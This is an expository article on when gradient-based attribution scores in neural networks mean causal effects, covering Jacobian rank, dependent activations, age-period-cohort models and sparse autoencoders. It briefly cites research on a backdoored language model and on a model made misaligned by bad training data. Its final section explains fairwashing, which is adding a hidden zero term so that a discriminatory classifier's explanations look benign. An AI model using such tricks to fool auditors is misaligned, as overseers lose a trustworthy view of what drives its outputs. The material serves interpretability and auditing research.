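# What gradients mean when a model's variables determine one another

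## Derivatives, activations and attribution scores

An attribution score is a number that a researcher assigns to part of a neural network or its input to indicate how much that part contributed to an output. Most methods that need little compute start from a gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each variable changes. Language model safety researchers use these scores to look for the parts of a model behind an unwanted output, such as a lie or dangerous advice, and they often take a high score to mean that the part helped cause the output. A gradient supports that interpretation only under certain conditions on the other variables, because each rate describes the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed. Inside a network, the others often cannot stay fixed, because the network computes all of them from the same input. Economists have long had a similar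 dispute over when a coefficient in a system of equations measures a causal effect.

### Partial and total derivatives

Take a function $f(x, y)$ of two variables. Its partial derivative with respect to $x$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $x$ moves and $y$ stays fixed:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{f(x+\delta,\, y) - f(x,\, y)}{\delta}$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) defines the gradient as the vector of a function's partial derivatives, one for each variable. If $f = 5x - 2y$, the gradient is $(5, -2)$ everywhere. The calculation is the same whether or not $x$ can change without $y$ changing.

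Suppose that $y$ always equals $3x$. A rise of one in $x$ then brings a rise of three in $y$, and $f$ changes by $5 - 2 \times 3 = -1$. That figure is the total derivative, the rate of change of $f$ when $x$ moves and everything that depends on $x$ moves too:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dx}$$

The first term is the partial derivative, and the second is the change that comes through $y$. Here the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, so the total derivative has the opposite sign to the partial derivative.

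A partial derivative also depends on which other variables are held fixed, even when those variables can vary independently. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* gives the example of a country whose military spending depends only on its GDP per head and its population. One can measure how spending changes with GDP per head while holding either population or total GDP constant, and both sound like "other things being equal".

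Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Let spending be $M = 4P\sqrt{g}$, where $P$ is population and $g$ is GDP per head in dollars, and let the country have 10 million people and a GDP per head of 40,000 dollars. It spends 8 billion dollars, or 800 dollars a person. With population constant, one more dollar of GDP per head raises spending by 100,000 dollars. With total GDP constant, the same extra dollar per head is possible only if the country has 250 fewer people, which takes away 250 × 800 = 200,000 dollars. The net change is a fall of 100,000 dollars. In symbols, with total GDP written as $G = gP$ and a subscript for whatever stays fixed:

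$$\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial g}\right)_{G} = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial g}\right)_{P} + \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial P}\right)_{g}\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial g}\right)_{G} = 100{,}000 + 800 \times (-250)$$

Had the country spent a flat 2% of its total GDP instead, the first derivative would have been 200,000 dollars and the second zero.

The subscripts are standard in thermodynamics, where pressure, volume and temperature constrain one another, so confusion is always a risk. Physics LibreTexts' *Multivariate Calculus* introduces them with a cylinder, whose volume grows with height if the radius stays fixed and shrinks at the same rate if the area of the side stays fixed. It also mentions a physicist who published a serious error because he had not written out the list of variables.

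MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Non-independent Variables* conclude that when an equation ties variables together, $\partial w/\partial x$ "has no definite meaning" until one says which variables to treat as independent. Their example is $w = x^2 + y^2 + z^2$ with $z = x^2 + y^2$. The second equation confines the point $(x, y, z)$ to a bowl-shaped surface, and $w$ is the square of the point's distance from the origin. At $(1, 0, 1)$, moving $x$ with $y$ fixed takes the point up the side of the bowl, and $w$ rises at a rate of 6. Moving $x$ with $z$ fixed takes the point around the bowl at constant height, and $w$ does not change. Differentiating $w$ as though $x$, $y$ and $z$ were independent gives $2x = 2$, which the notes call the formal partial derivative, but this is not the rate for any movement along the bowl.

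### Networks, activations and backpropagation

A neural network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes along the way. In a language model, the input is a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score, or logit, for each token that might come next. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of such models, describes the layers between input and output. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

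A much smaller network will do for most purposes. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three activations:

$$a_1 = x_1, \qquad a_2 = x_2, \qquad a_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

The output is $y = 2a_1 + a_2 - 3a_3$. When both inputs equal 1, the activations are 1, 1 and 2, and the output is −3.

Backpropagation computes derivatives through such a chain. The network first runs forward on an input and stores its activations. Backpropagation then works back from the output one function at a time, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives it already has by those of the preceding function. A single backward pass yields the derivative of one output with respect to every activation in the network. In the three-unit example, the first step back gives 2, 1 and −3 for the activations, and the second gives $2 - 3 = -1$ for $x_1$ and $1 - 3 = -2$ for $x_2$. The derivatives for the inputs include every route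 to the output, whereas the 2 for $a_1$ is the derivative with $a_2$ and $a_3$ held fixed.

### Scores built from gradients

The gradient is itself the simplest attribution score: a large partial derivative marks a variable to which the output is sensitive. In a linear model it is just the coefficient. People who debug linear models usually multiply each coefficient by the value of its variable, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the same step in a deep network gives a second score, gradient times activation:

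$$a_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $F$ is the output of interest, often the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. The product estimates how much $F$ would fall if $a_i$ went to zero and nothing else at that stage changed. The estimate is exact when $F$ is a straight-line function of $a_i$ and gets worse as $F$ becomes more curved. In the three-unit example with both inputs at 1, the scores are 2, 1 and −6, which add up to the output of −3.

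The two scores can rank the same activations differently, since an activation of zero gets a product of zero however steep its gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the gradient as identifying the activations that could most strongly push a model towards a given completion, and the product as identifying those that did. They measure each activation relative to its average over many prompts instead of zero, so the score estimates the effect of setting the activation to its average rather than removing it.

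Both scores fail where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation, although $x$ is the only variable there is and the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a chosen baseline $x'$, such as a black image:

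$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the partial derivative over all the points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The factor in front multiplies that average slope by the change in the variable. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, the variable changes by 2, and the score is 1. The scores for all the variables add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations for each input. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for internal activations.

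Attribution scores can depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each variable a score of $1/2$. From $(1, 0)$, it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes between the baseline and the point. Both answers are valid, since each compares the same output with a different baseline.

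In recent work on language models, researchers usually assign attribution scores to features, which they obtain with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to convert an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then to rebuild the vector from the list. Each entry corresponds to a feature with a fixed direction, and the rebuilt vector is a sum of a few of these directions, each weighted by its entry. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

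For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders. The largest has about 34 million features and takes its input from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on any token, and the reconstructed vectors account for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Templeton and colleagues score a feature by multiplying the gradient along its direction by its activation.

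### Reading a high score as a cause

One example from Templeton and colleagues shows the appeal of such a score. They prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and scored each feature's contribution to the answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A search by activation strength would probably have missed the Lakers and California features, which ranked 70th and 97th by that measure. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the scores mainly identified features of the input or the output. They describe attribution as a way of identifying "causally important features", and also used it to find features that contribute to the model's refusals of harmful requests.

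Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI applied the method to a model whose training on inaccurate health information had made it misbehave much more widely. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the same prompts, one acceptable and one misaligned, and picked the 100 features whose scores differed most between the two. They write that the score is meant to estimate "which latents actually caused a given completion", where a latent is a feature in the sense used here. They then pushed the model's activations along each feature's direction and graded the resulting completions.

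Others are more cautious about the word "cause". *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses gradient times activation to rank features in a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The backdoor in this model is tied to French output. The paper uses the ranking only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that alter the features, and holds that attribution and intervention need separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues call gradients a local proxy that does not establish causal necessity. Sarpong and Commey hold that gradient-based scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies seldom state. Their survey mostly concerns a model's inputs, where the concern is that inputs tend to vary together. A network's activations can be tied together much more tightly, since the network's equations may fix one activation once the others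 are known.

A claim that a component causes a deceptive answer is a claim about what would happen if that component were different. A score built from partial derivatives assumes that the component changes while the others at the same stage keep their values. Zhang and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of an intervention, which sets one internal object to a new value while "all other causal factors are held constant". Gradient times activation also assumes that the slope at the present value stays the same all the way to zero. Integrated gradients relaxes this second assumption but keeps the first, because every slope it averages is still a partial derivative.

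The condition is harmless for variables that are variation-free, meaning that each can take any of its values whatever values the others take. The activations in the three-unit example are not variation-free. The activation $a_1$ rises only when $x_1$ does, and if $x_1$ rises by one while $x_2$ stays fixed, $a_3$ also rises and the output falls by one. Yet the gradient for $a_1$ is 2, which could be misread as evidence that increasing $a_1$ increases the output.

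## When one variable cannot change alone

Statistics students meet this difficulty when they fit a curve. Reed College's *Daily Problem #6* (2014), an exercise for an economics course, presents a regression of hourly wage on years of experience and on the square of that number, fitted to 4,733 observations. With experience written as $e$, the estimates that Reed College gives are, after rounding:

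$$\text{wage} = 6.04 + 0.443\,e - 0.00873\,e^2$$

It is tempting to read 0.443 as the value of one more year: 44 cents an hour, other things in the equation being equal. But the only other variable in the equation is $e^2$. A worker with ten years of experience has a squared experience of 100, and a year later it is 121. The 44 cents would belong to a worker with eleven years of experience whose squared experience was still 100, and there are no such workers. The meaningful slope is the total derivative, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the two coefficients:

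$$\frac{d\,\text{wage}}{de} = b_1 + 2b_2 e = 0.443 - 0.0175\,e$$

At ten years of experience, the predicted wage rises by about 27 cents per extra year. The slope reaches zero at around 25 years, and at thirty years it is about minus 8 cents. The slope equals $b_1$ only at zero experience, where the derivative of the squared term is zero.

For the same reason, lecture notes from the University of Chicago say it "makes no sense" to interpret a single coefficient of a polynomial. *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (Hoaglin, 2016) discusses a regression on $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product. Changing $x_1$ with $x_2$ fixed also changes the product, so the slope in $x_1$ is $b_1 + b_3 x_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_3$ are the coefficients of $x_1$ and the product.

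### Exact dependence and correlation

Experience and its square are functionally dependent, meaning that the value of one exactly determines the value of the other. In other cases, several variables together determine another. Variables without any such relation may be variation-free, which LeRoy (2024), in *Reconsidering Causation*, defines to mean that the values each variable can take do not depend on the values of the others. Goel (2025), in *Estimator of What?*, explicitly requires functional independence for equating a regression coefficient with the derivative of the regression function. Textbooks often equate the two without stating this condition.

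*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) builds free variation into its definition of a causal effect and distinguishes a global version of this condition from a local one. The global version requires the domain (the set of combinations that can occur) to be a Cartesian product, so that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the others. The local version requires this only in a neighbourhood of each point.

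Suppose a firm can spend up to 100 dollars on labour and machines together. It could spend 90 on either but not on both, so the two amounts are not variation-free globally. If it spends 30 on labour and 40 on machines, it can raise either amount a little without changing the other, so they are variation-free locally. If the firm must instead spend exactly 100, every extra dollar on labour takes a dollar from machines, so neither amount can change alone, even slightly.

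An inequality limits the variables in the first case, and an equation limits them in the second. The MIT course notes *Non-independent Variables* give the rule of thumb that inequalities usually leave the dimension of a domain unchanged, while each equation usually lowers it by one. The pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of gas obey one equation, so the possible states form a surface and only two of the three variables can be independent. The rule fails when one equation follows from the others.

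Correlation is a weaker relationship. LeRoy's example is a pair of normally distributed variables with a nonzero correlation, which are not statistically independent but are still variation-free. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, knowing the first reduces the second's standard deviation to about 0.14 but rules out no value. The remaining spread vanishes only when the correlation is exactly 1 or −1.

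Hoaglin uses data on 22 foreign cars from 1978 to illustrate the practical trouble that correlation causes. Heavier cars have bigger engines, and both weight and engine size go with higher fuel use. A regression on weight alone gives 0.0022 extra gallons per 100 miles for each pound, and adding engine size cuts the figure to 0.0004. At any given engine size the cars cover only a narrow range of weights, so the data provide little information about the effect of weight by itself. For that reason Hoaglin rejects the phrase "held constant" even for predictors that are merely correlated.

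A car's weight and engine size are correlated, but a driver can add weight without changing the engine. More data or an experiment could therefore separate weight from engine size, but neither could separate experience from its square, because one determines the other. Researchers who study a neural network are well placed to deal with correlation because they can run the network on as many new inputs as they like. New inputs can't remove exact dependence, because the network's own equations create it.

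### The three-unit example

Substituting the inputs into the output of the three-unit example gives

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3(x_1 + x_2) = -x_1 - 2x_2$$

This holds for every input, so raising $x_1$ always lowers the output, although the partial derivative for $a_1$ is +2.

When both inputs are 1, the activations are (1, 1, 2) and the output is −3. Raising $a_1$ alone by one would give (2, 1, 2) and an output of −1, and the +2 refers to this rise. No input produces that pattern, because it would need $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 2$. The reachable set, meaning the activation patterns that some input produces, is the plane on which $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$, and (2, 1, 2) lies off it.

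One can still ask how $y$ changes with $a_1$ along the plane, as long as one names the variable that stays fixed:

$$\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_1}\right)_{a_2} = 2 - 3 = -1, \qquad \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_1}\right)_{a_3} = 2 - 1 = +1$$

In the first case, $a_3$ rises along with $a_1$. In the second, $x_2$ falls as $x_1$ rises, so $a_2$ falls by as much as $a_1$ rises. Changing the inputs can produce either result, but it cannot raise $a_1$ while $a_2$ and $a_3$ both stay fixed, which is the change the gradient describes.

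Checking correlations would probably miss this dependence. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and equally widely, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of about 0.71 with $a_3$. Each pair is variation-free, so the relation appears only when all three are examined together. For instance, $a_1$ and $a_3$ can take any two values if $x_2$ makes up the difference.

### A test for one unit

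Linear algebra turns this into a test for any network with continuous inputs. Let the network compute $n$ activations, or units, from $m$ input numbers. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of their partial derivatives, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. A small change $\delta x$ in the inputs changes the activations by approximately

$$\delta a \approx J\,\delta x$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the columns of $J$. The set of all such sums is the column space of $J$, and its dimension is the rank of $J$. A change in unit $i$ alone points along the unit vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Such a small change is therefore possible only if $e_i$ lies in the column space, meaning that some input direction $v$ satisfies $Jv = e_i$.

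For the three-unit example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jv = \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_1 + v_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing only the first unit would require $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = 0$ and $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, which can't all hold. Changing only the second would require $v_1 = 0$, $v_2 = 1$ and the same zero sum, and changing only the third would require $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ and $v_1 + v_2 = 1$. These are also impossible, so no unit can change alone. Since $J$ is the same everywhere, this is true at every input.

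Equivalently, unit $i$ passes exactly when its row of $J$ is not a weighted sum of the other rows, which is often easier to check. Here each row is a sum or difference of the other two, so all three units fail. In a network with units $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_2$, the rank is again 2, but the first unit passes and only the other two fail. So if the rank is below the number of units, some units must fail, but the rank alone doesn't determine which. The number of units that pass is at most the rank, because the unit vectors of different units are linearly independent.

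The test concerns rates of change at a point, so its result may not hold for an actual step. The wage regression can be treated as a network with one input, $e$, and two units, $e$ and $e^2$. Its Jacobian is the single column $(1, 2e)$, which points along the first unit vector only when $e = 0$, so $b_1$ is the correct slope only there. Even from $e = 0$, any actual step changes the square a little. A unit can also fail the test and still be able to move alone. For example, a network whose only unit is $x^3$ fails at $x = 0$ because the derivative there is zero, yet the unit changes whenever $x$ does. Such points are exceptional. Wherever the rank stays the same throughout a neighbourhood, a unit that fails cannot move alone under any sufficiently small change of input. In ReLU networks, the linear approximation is exact until some unit switches on or off.

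### Wide layers and feature dictionaries

A layer of $n$ units that takes $m$ numbers as input, with $n$ larger than $m$, has a Jacobian with only $m$ columns. Its rank is therefore at most $m$, so at most $m$ units can change alone to first order. For typical weights none can, because any $m$ rows span the space of possible rows, which makes each unit's row a combination of the others. Feed-forward blocks in language models usually contain a layer of this kind, which expands the vector before a second layer shrinks it.

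In *Learning to Compress*, Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) trained a small network with 100 inputs and 200 units in each hidden layer. At most 100 of the first hidden layer's 200 pre-activations (its values before the nonlinearity) could therefore vary independently. Patel and Shwartz Ziv measured each layer's local rank, which is the average rank of the Jacobian of its pre-activations with respect to the input. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. Because singular values are rarely exactly zero, the researchers counted only those above a threshold. The count fell sharply late in training, both in this network and in one for recognising handwritten digits. After training, the layers responded appreciably to changes in fewer directions than their widths would allow.

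A nonlinearity such as ReLU complicates the count. A unit that ReLU has set to zero stays at zero when the input changes slightly, unless it is on the verge of switching on. If it stays at zero, its row in the Jacobian is all zeros, so it cannot move alone, but it does not constrain the other units. If $k$ units are active and $k$ is at most $m$, their rows may all be independent, and then each active unit can move alone. If $k$ exceeds $m$, their rows cannot all be independent.

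This matters most for sparse autoencoders, which have far more features than the vectors they encode have entries. Templeton and colleagues' largest one has 34 million features, which could never all vary freely. But on average fewer than 300 are active at once, and the vectors inside large language models typically have thousands of entries. The active features may therefore be locally free relative to the vector, meaning that each one can be increased by a small change to the vector that doesn't change the other active features.

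This freedom is limited. Two features that read nearly the same direction pass the test, but separating them takes a large change to the vector. If their directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99, the shortest change that raises one feature by 1 and leaves the other fixed has a length of about 7. A change that large may well switch on features that were at zero, so the count of active features would no longer hold. Also, features that can vary separately when the vector is changed directly may not be able to do so when only the prompt changes, because the network computes the vector from the prompt and there may be no prompt that produces the required change.

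### Later layers

Each layer's activations are a function of those before it, and this creates dependence however wide the layers are. Let one group of units have Jacobian $J$ with respect to the input, and let a later group depend on the input only through the first, with Jacobian $G$ with respect to it. The Jacobian for both groups together is

$$\begin{pmatrix} J \\ GJ \end{pmatrix}$$

To move a later unit alone, an input change $v$ would have to leave the whole first group fixed, which means $Jv = 0$. But then $GJv = 0$, so no later unit can be moved alone. An earlier unit can be moved alone only if some input change moves it without affecting, to first order, any later unit in the list. A researcher who lists important units from several layers therefore cannot treat them as separately adjustable without checking which units depend on which.

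Depth also limits the rank within a single layer. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) includes the rule that the rank of a composition of functions is at most the smaller of their ranks. If every route from the input passes through a layer of ten units, the Jacobian of any later layer has rank at most ten, even if that layer has thousands of units.

A language model's residual stream has no such narrow layer, because it keeps the same width throughout. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 text samples. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, each layer's Jacobian is a square matrix. The ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value runs from about a hundred in some middle layers to about a million in early and late ones. These ratios are large but finite,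 so the matrices have full rank. In principle, then, for any entry of a layer's output vector, some small change to the input vector changes that entry alone.

Across the whole depth of the model, the picture is much less favourable. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

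Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. If $r$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. If one is much larger than the rest, the effective rank is close to 1, even when none is zero. The effective rank for all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B together is 6.7, so a random small change at the bottom of the model shows up at the top almost entirely in about seven directions. For Gemma 4 E4B it is 5.9. For OLMo 3 7B it is about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training produced much of the narrowing.

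The other 4,089 directions can still be reachable when the effective rank is seven. A product of full-rank square matrices has full rank, so every entry at the top still passes the test relative to the vector at the bottom. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) likewise fits power laws, which decline without ever reaching zero, to the singular values of Jacobians from the middle to the last block of four models. In a related analysis, it uses only the top 100 singular values of each Jacobian because the rest may be noise. But when the effective rank is low, moving one entry alone will usually take a far larger change at the bottom than moving several together. The linear approximation behind the test may not hold for a change that large.

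### Discrete tokens

So far the inputs have been continuous, but a language model's inputs are discrete tokens. The model looks up a fixed vector, the embedding, for each token. The derivative with respect to an embedding is well defined, but even a small step along it generally gives a vector that is not any token's embedding. Because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, there are finitely many possible prompts. The reachable set for any layer is therefore a finite set of points, and no activation can change by an arbitrarily small amount, either alone or together with others.

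*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dependence among these points is especially tight. It proves that, for standard language models with smooth components and randomly initialised weights, different prompts give different final vectors at the last token with probability one, and that this remains true after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector. Exceptions are possible if, for example, a developer gives two tokens identical embeddings or rounds the model's numbers coarsely.

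If the last vector identifies the prompt, it also determines every other activation in the run, because the prompt determines them all. So no other activation can change while that vector stays the same. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses the same property at earlier layers. Given the vectors at all positions in a layer, it recovers the text one token at a time, trying candidate tokens until the resulting vector matches the one at that position.

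Even when the set of possible values is finite, a variable can sometimes change alone by jumping from one value to another. If the inputs of the three-unit example could only be 0 or 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ would still form a Cartesian product of four combinations, so either could change while the other stayed fixed, and only adding $a_3$ would break the product. In a language model that reads from left to right, replacing a token leaves all activations at earlier positions unchanged, but it replaces a vector of thousands of entries at the token's own position. Two prompts could in theory differ in only one of those entries, but this would take an extraordinary coincidence, and the architecture gives no reason to expect one.

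### Where variables are free

None of this affects variables that can change alone. A pixel in an image can take any value regardless of the other pixels, so its gradient describes a change that someone could make with an image editor, even if the result doesn't look like a photograph. Tokens can also change alone, though only in discrete jumps, because any token can appear at any position. A network's weights can usually change alone too, unless its designer has forced some of them to be equal, so the gradients used in training usually describe changes that an optimiser could make to one weight at a time.

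Activations can also be free, if a layer is no wider than its input and its rows are independent. Replace the three units with two, $b_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $b_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The same output is now

$$y = -\tfrac{3}{2}\, b_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, b_2$$

Raising both inputs by one half raises $b_1$ by one without changing $b_2$, and the output falls by 1.5, exactly as the gradient predicts. The prediction is still correct if the two units are correlated over some set of inputs, for example because $x_1$ varies much more than $x_2$.

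Even when activations depend on one another, a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a joint change that some input can produce. In the three-unit example, raising $x_1$ by one changes the activations by (1, 0, 1), and the partial derivatives correctly predict a change of $2 + 0 - 3 = -1$ in the output. The problem arises only when someone treats the +2 in that sum, taken by itself, as the effect of $a_1$.

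## One behaviour, many gradients

In the three-unit example, $a_3 - a_1 - a_2$ equals zero on every input. Another network could therefore compute the same three activations and add any multiple $c$ of that quantity to its output:

$$y = 2a_1 + a_2 - 3a_3 + c\,(a_3 - a_1 - a_2) = (2-c)\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_2 + (c-3)\,a_3$$

Both networks give the same output for every input, because the added term is always zero, but their partial derivatives differ. With $c = 2$, the weights on the activations change from (2, 1, −3) to (0, −1, −1), so $a_1$ goes from having the largest positive weight to having no influence. With both inputs at 1, the gradient-times-activation scores change from 2, 1 and −6 to 0, −1 and −2. Both sets of scores add up to the output of −3, so checking completeness would not reveal the difference. Setting $c = 1$ removes the influence of $a_2$ instead, and $c = 3$ removes that of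 $a_3$.

The general argument assumes that an exact relation holds among the activations on every input, and that another network can compute the same activations and differ only by a term that is zero whenever the relation holds. The two networks then behave identically but have different gradients, so no amount of behavioural evidence can determine the gradient.

A conclusion about causes also requires the premise that an activation has the same causal role in any two networks that behave alike. If this premise is true, the gradient does not measure causal role, because $a_1$ has a gradient of 2 in one network and 0 in the other. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

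Whether such a network exists depends on the architecture. The relation in the three-unit example is linear, so a linear output layer can include the extra term. If the units were $e$ and $e^2$, as in the wage regression, the extra term would be $c\,(u_2 - u_1^2)$, which a linear output layer cannot compute from $u_1$ and $u_2$. This is why the regression has unique estimates even though neither variable can change alone. If several nonlinear layers follow the activations, they can usually approximate a nonlinear term, so such a network is more likely to exist.

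### What behaviour determines

Let $p$ be the gradient of the output with respect to a group of activations, and let $J$ be their Jacobian with respect to the input. A small input change $v$ moves the output by $p \cdot Jv$. Behaviour fixes this number for every $v$, so it fixes the derivative along every direction within the reachable set. Two gradients $p$ and $\tilde p$ are compatible with the same behaviour if

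$$J^\top p = J^\top \tilde p$$

Their difference is then perpendicular to every column of $J$. In the three-unit example, the perpendicular direction is (−1, −1, 1), and $c$ is the multiple of this vector that is added. For any $c$, the weights on $a_1$ and $a_3$ add up to −1, the derivative with respect to $x_1$, and the weights on $a_2$ and $a_3$ add up to −2, the derivative with respect to $x_2$.

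If some $v$ gives $Jv = e_i$, unit $i$ can move alone, and its partial derivative equals $p \cdot Jv$, which behaviour fixes. If no $v$ does, some vector perpendicular to the columns of $J$ has a nonzero entry in place $i$, and adding it to the gradient changes that partial derivative. So behaviour fixes a unit's partial derivative exactly when the unit can move alone, as long as the rest of the network is free to compute the extra term.

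A language model's reachable set is finite, so strictly speaking, its behaviour determines the differences in output between prompts but not derivatives. Researchers who speak of directions along the reachable set assume that its points lie close to a smooth surface.

### Age, period and cohort

Social scientists have worked with the same equation for decades. A person's age plus their year of birth gives the calendar year, so age, cohort (year of birth) and period (calendar year) are related exactly as $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are. Studies of social change try to separate the effects of growing older, of events that affect everyone in a given year, and of belonging to a particular generation. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, write the three slopes as $\alpha$ for age, $\pi$ for period and $\gamma$ for cohort. For any number $v$, the following slopes fit the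 data equally well:

$$\alpha^* = \alpha + v, \qquad \pi^* = \pi - v, \qquad \gamma^* = \gamma + v$$

One of their examples is vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test scores rise by 2 points per decade of age and 1 point per decade of birth year, and fall by 3 points per decade of calendar time. This would be plausible if people learn words as they grow older, later generations get more schooling, and everyone reads less than they used to. Setting $v = -2$ changes the slopes to 0 for age, −1 for cohort and −1 for period. Ageing now has no effect and being born later lowers the score, but every prediction stays the same, including linear forecasts of future years.

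A different study design doesn't solve the problem. A survey in a single year compares older people with younger people who were also born later, so it measures $\alpha - \gamma$, which is +1 here. A study that follows one birth cohort over time measures $\alpha + \pi$, which is −1. These match the two derivatives of $y$ with respect to $a_1$ along the plane, one with $a_3$ fixed and the other with $a_2$ fixed. Both are correct, but neither is the effect of age alone.

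The data do determine the nonlinear effects. In a model that adds up separate effects of age, period and cohort, only straight-line terms can cancel one another at every age and in every period. A researcher can therefore learn how sharply the age curve bends, but not the age at which it peaks.

Many statistical methods pick one solution by preferring small effects. Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman (2025), in *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization*, show how this preference can determine the answer. Ten age groups and ten periods produce nineteen cohorts. If all squared effects carry the same penalty, the cohort slope is penalised about seven times as heavily as the age or period slope, which pulls it towards zero. They compared three methods on artificial data with known slopes. When they drew the slopes and the nonlinear effects at random, no method recovered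 the slopes. A method that penalises jumps between neighbouring groups did better when purely linear effects were unlikely, but they conclude that no single method suits every case.

Some researchers report only what the data can determine. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* uses a method that separates the curvatures from "drift", the combined linear effect of period and cohort. In the vocabulary example, drift is −2 for every value of $v$.

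Others bring in outside information. Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, measure the mechanisms through which at least one of the variables acts. If year of birth affected vocabulary only through schooling, for example, a researcher could estimate its effect on schooling and schooling's effect on vocabulary, then multiply the two. This works because schooling varies among people born in the same year.

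### Manipulating explanations

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) used this freedom to disguise how a classifier makes its decisions. The paper studied gradients with respect to a model's inputs, whose dependence on one another comes from the data. Real images, for example, lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns.

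Their main theorem assumes that the data lie on a surface of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target explanation, another classifier agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has a gradient that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The proof keeps the $d$ components of the gradient along the surface, which are fixed by the classifier's values there, and sets the other $D - d$ equal to the target. After rescaling, each of the $d$ components contributes a squared error of at most 1, which gives the bound. If images of 784 pixels could vary in only 20 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.026.

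For example, a bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily. The bank then adds a third variable, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the classifier without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the decision appears to be about money in a chart of the scores.

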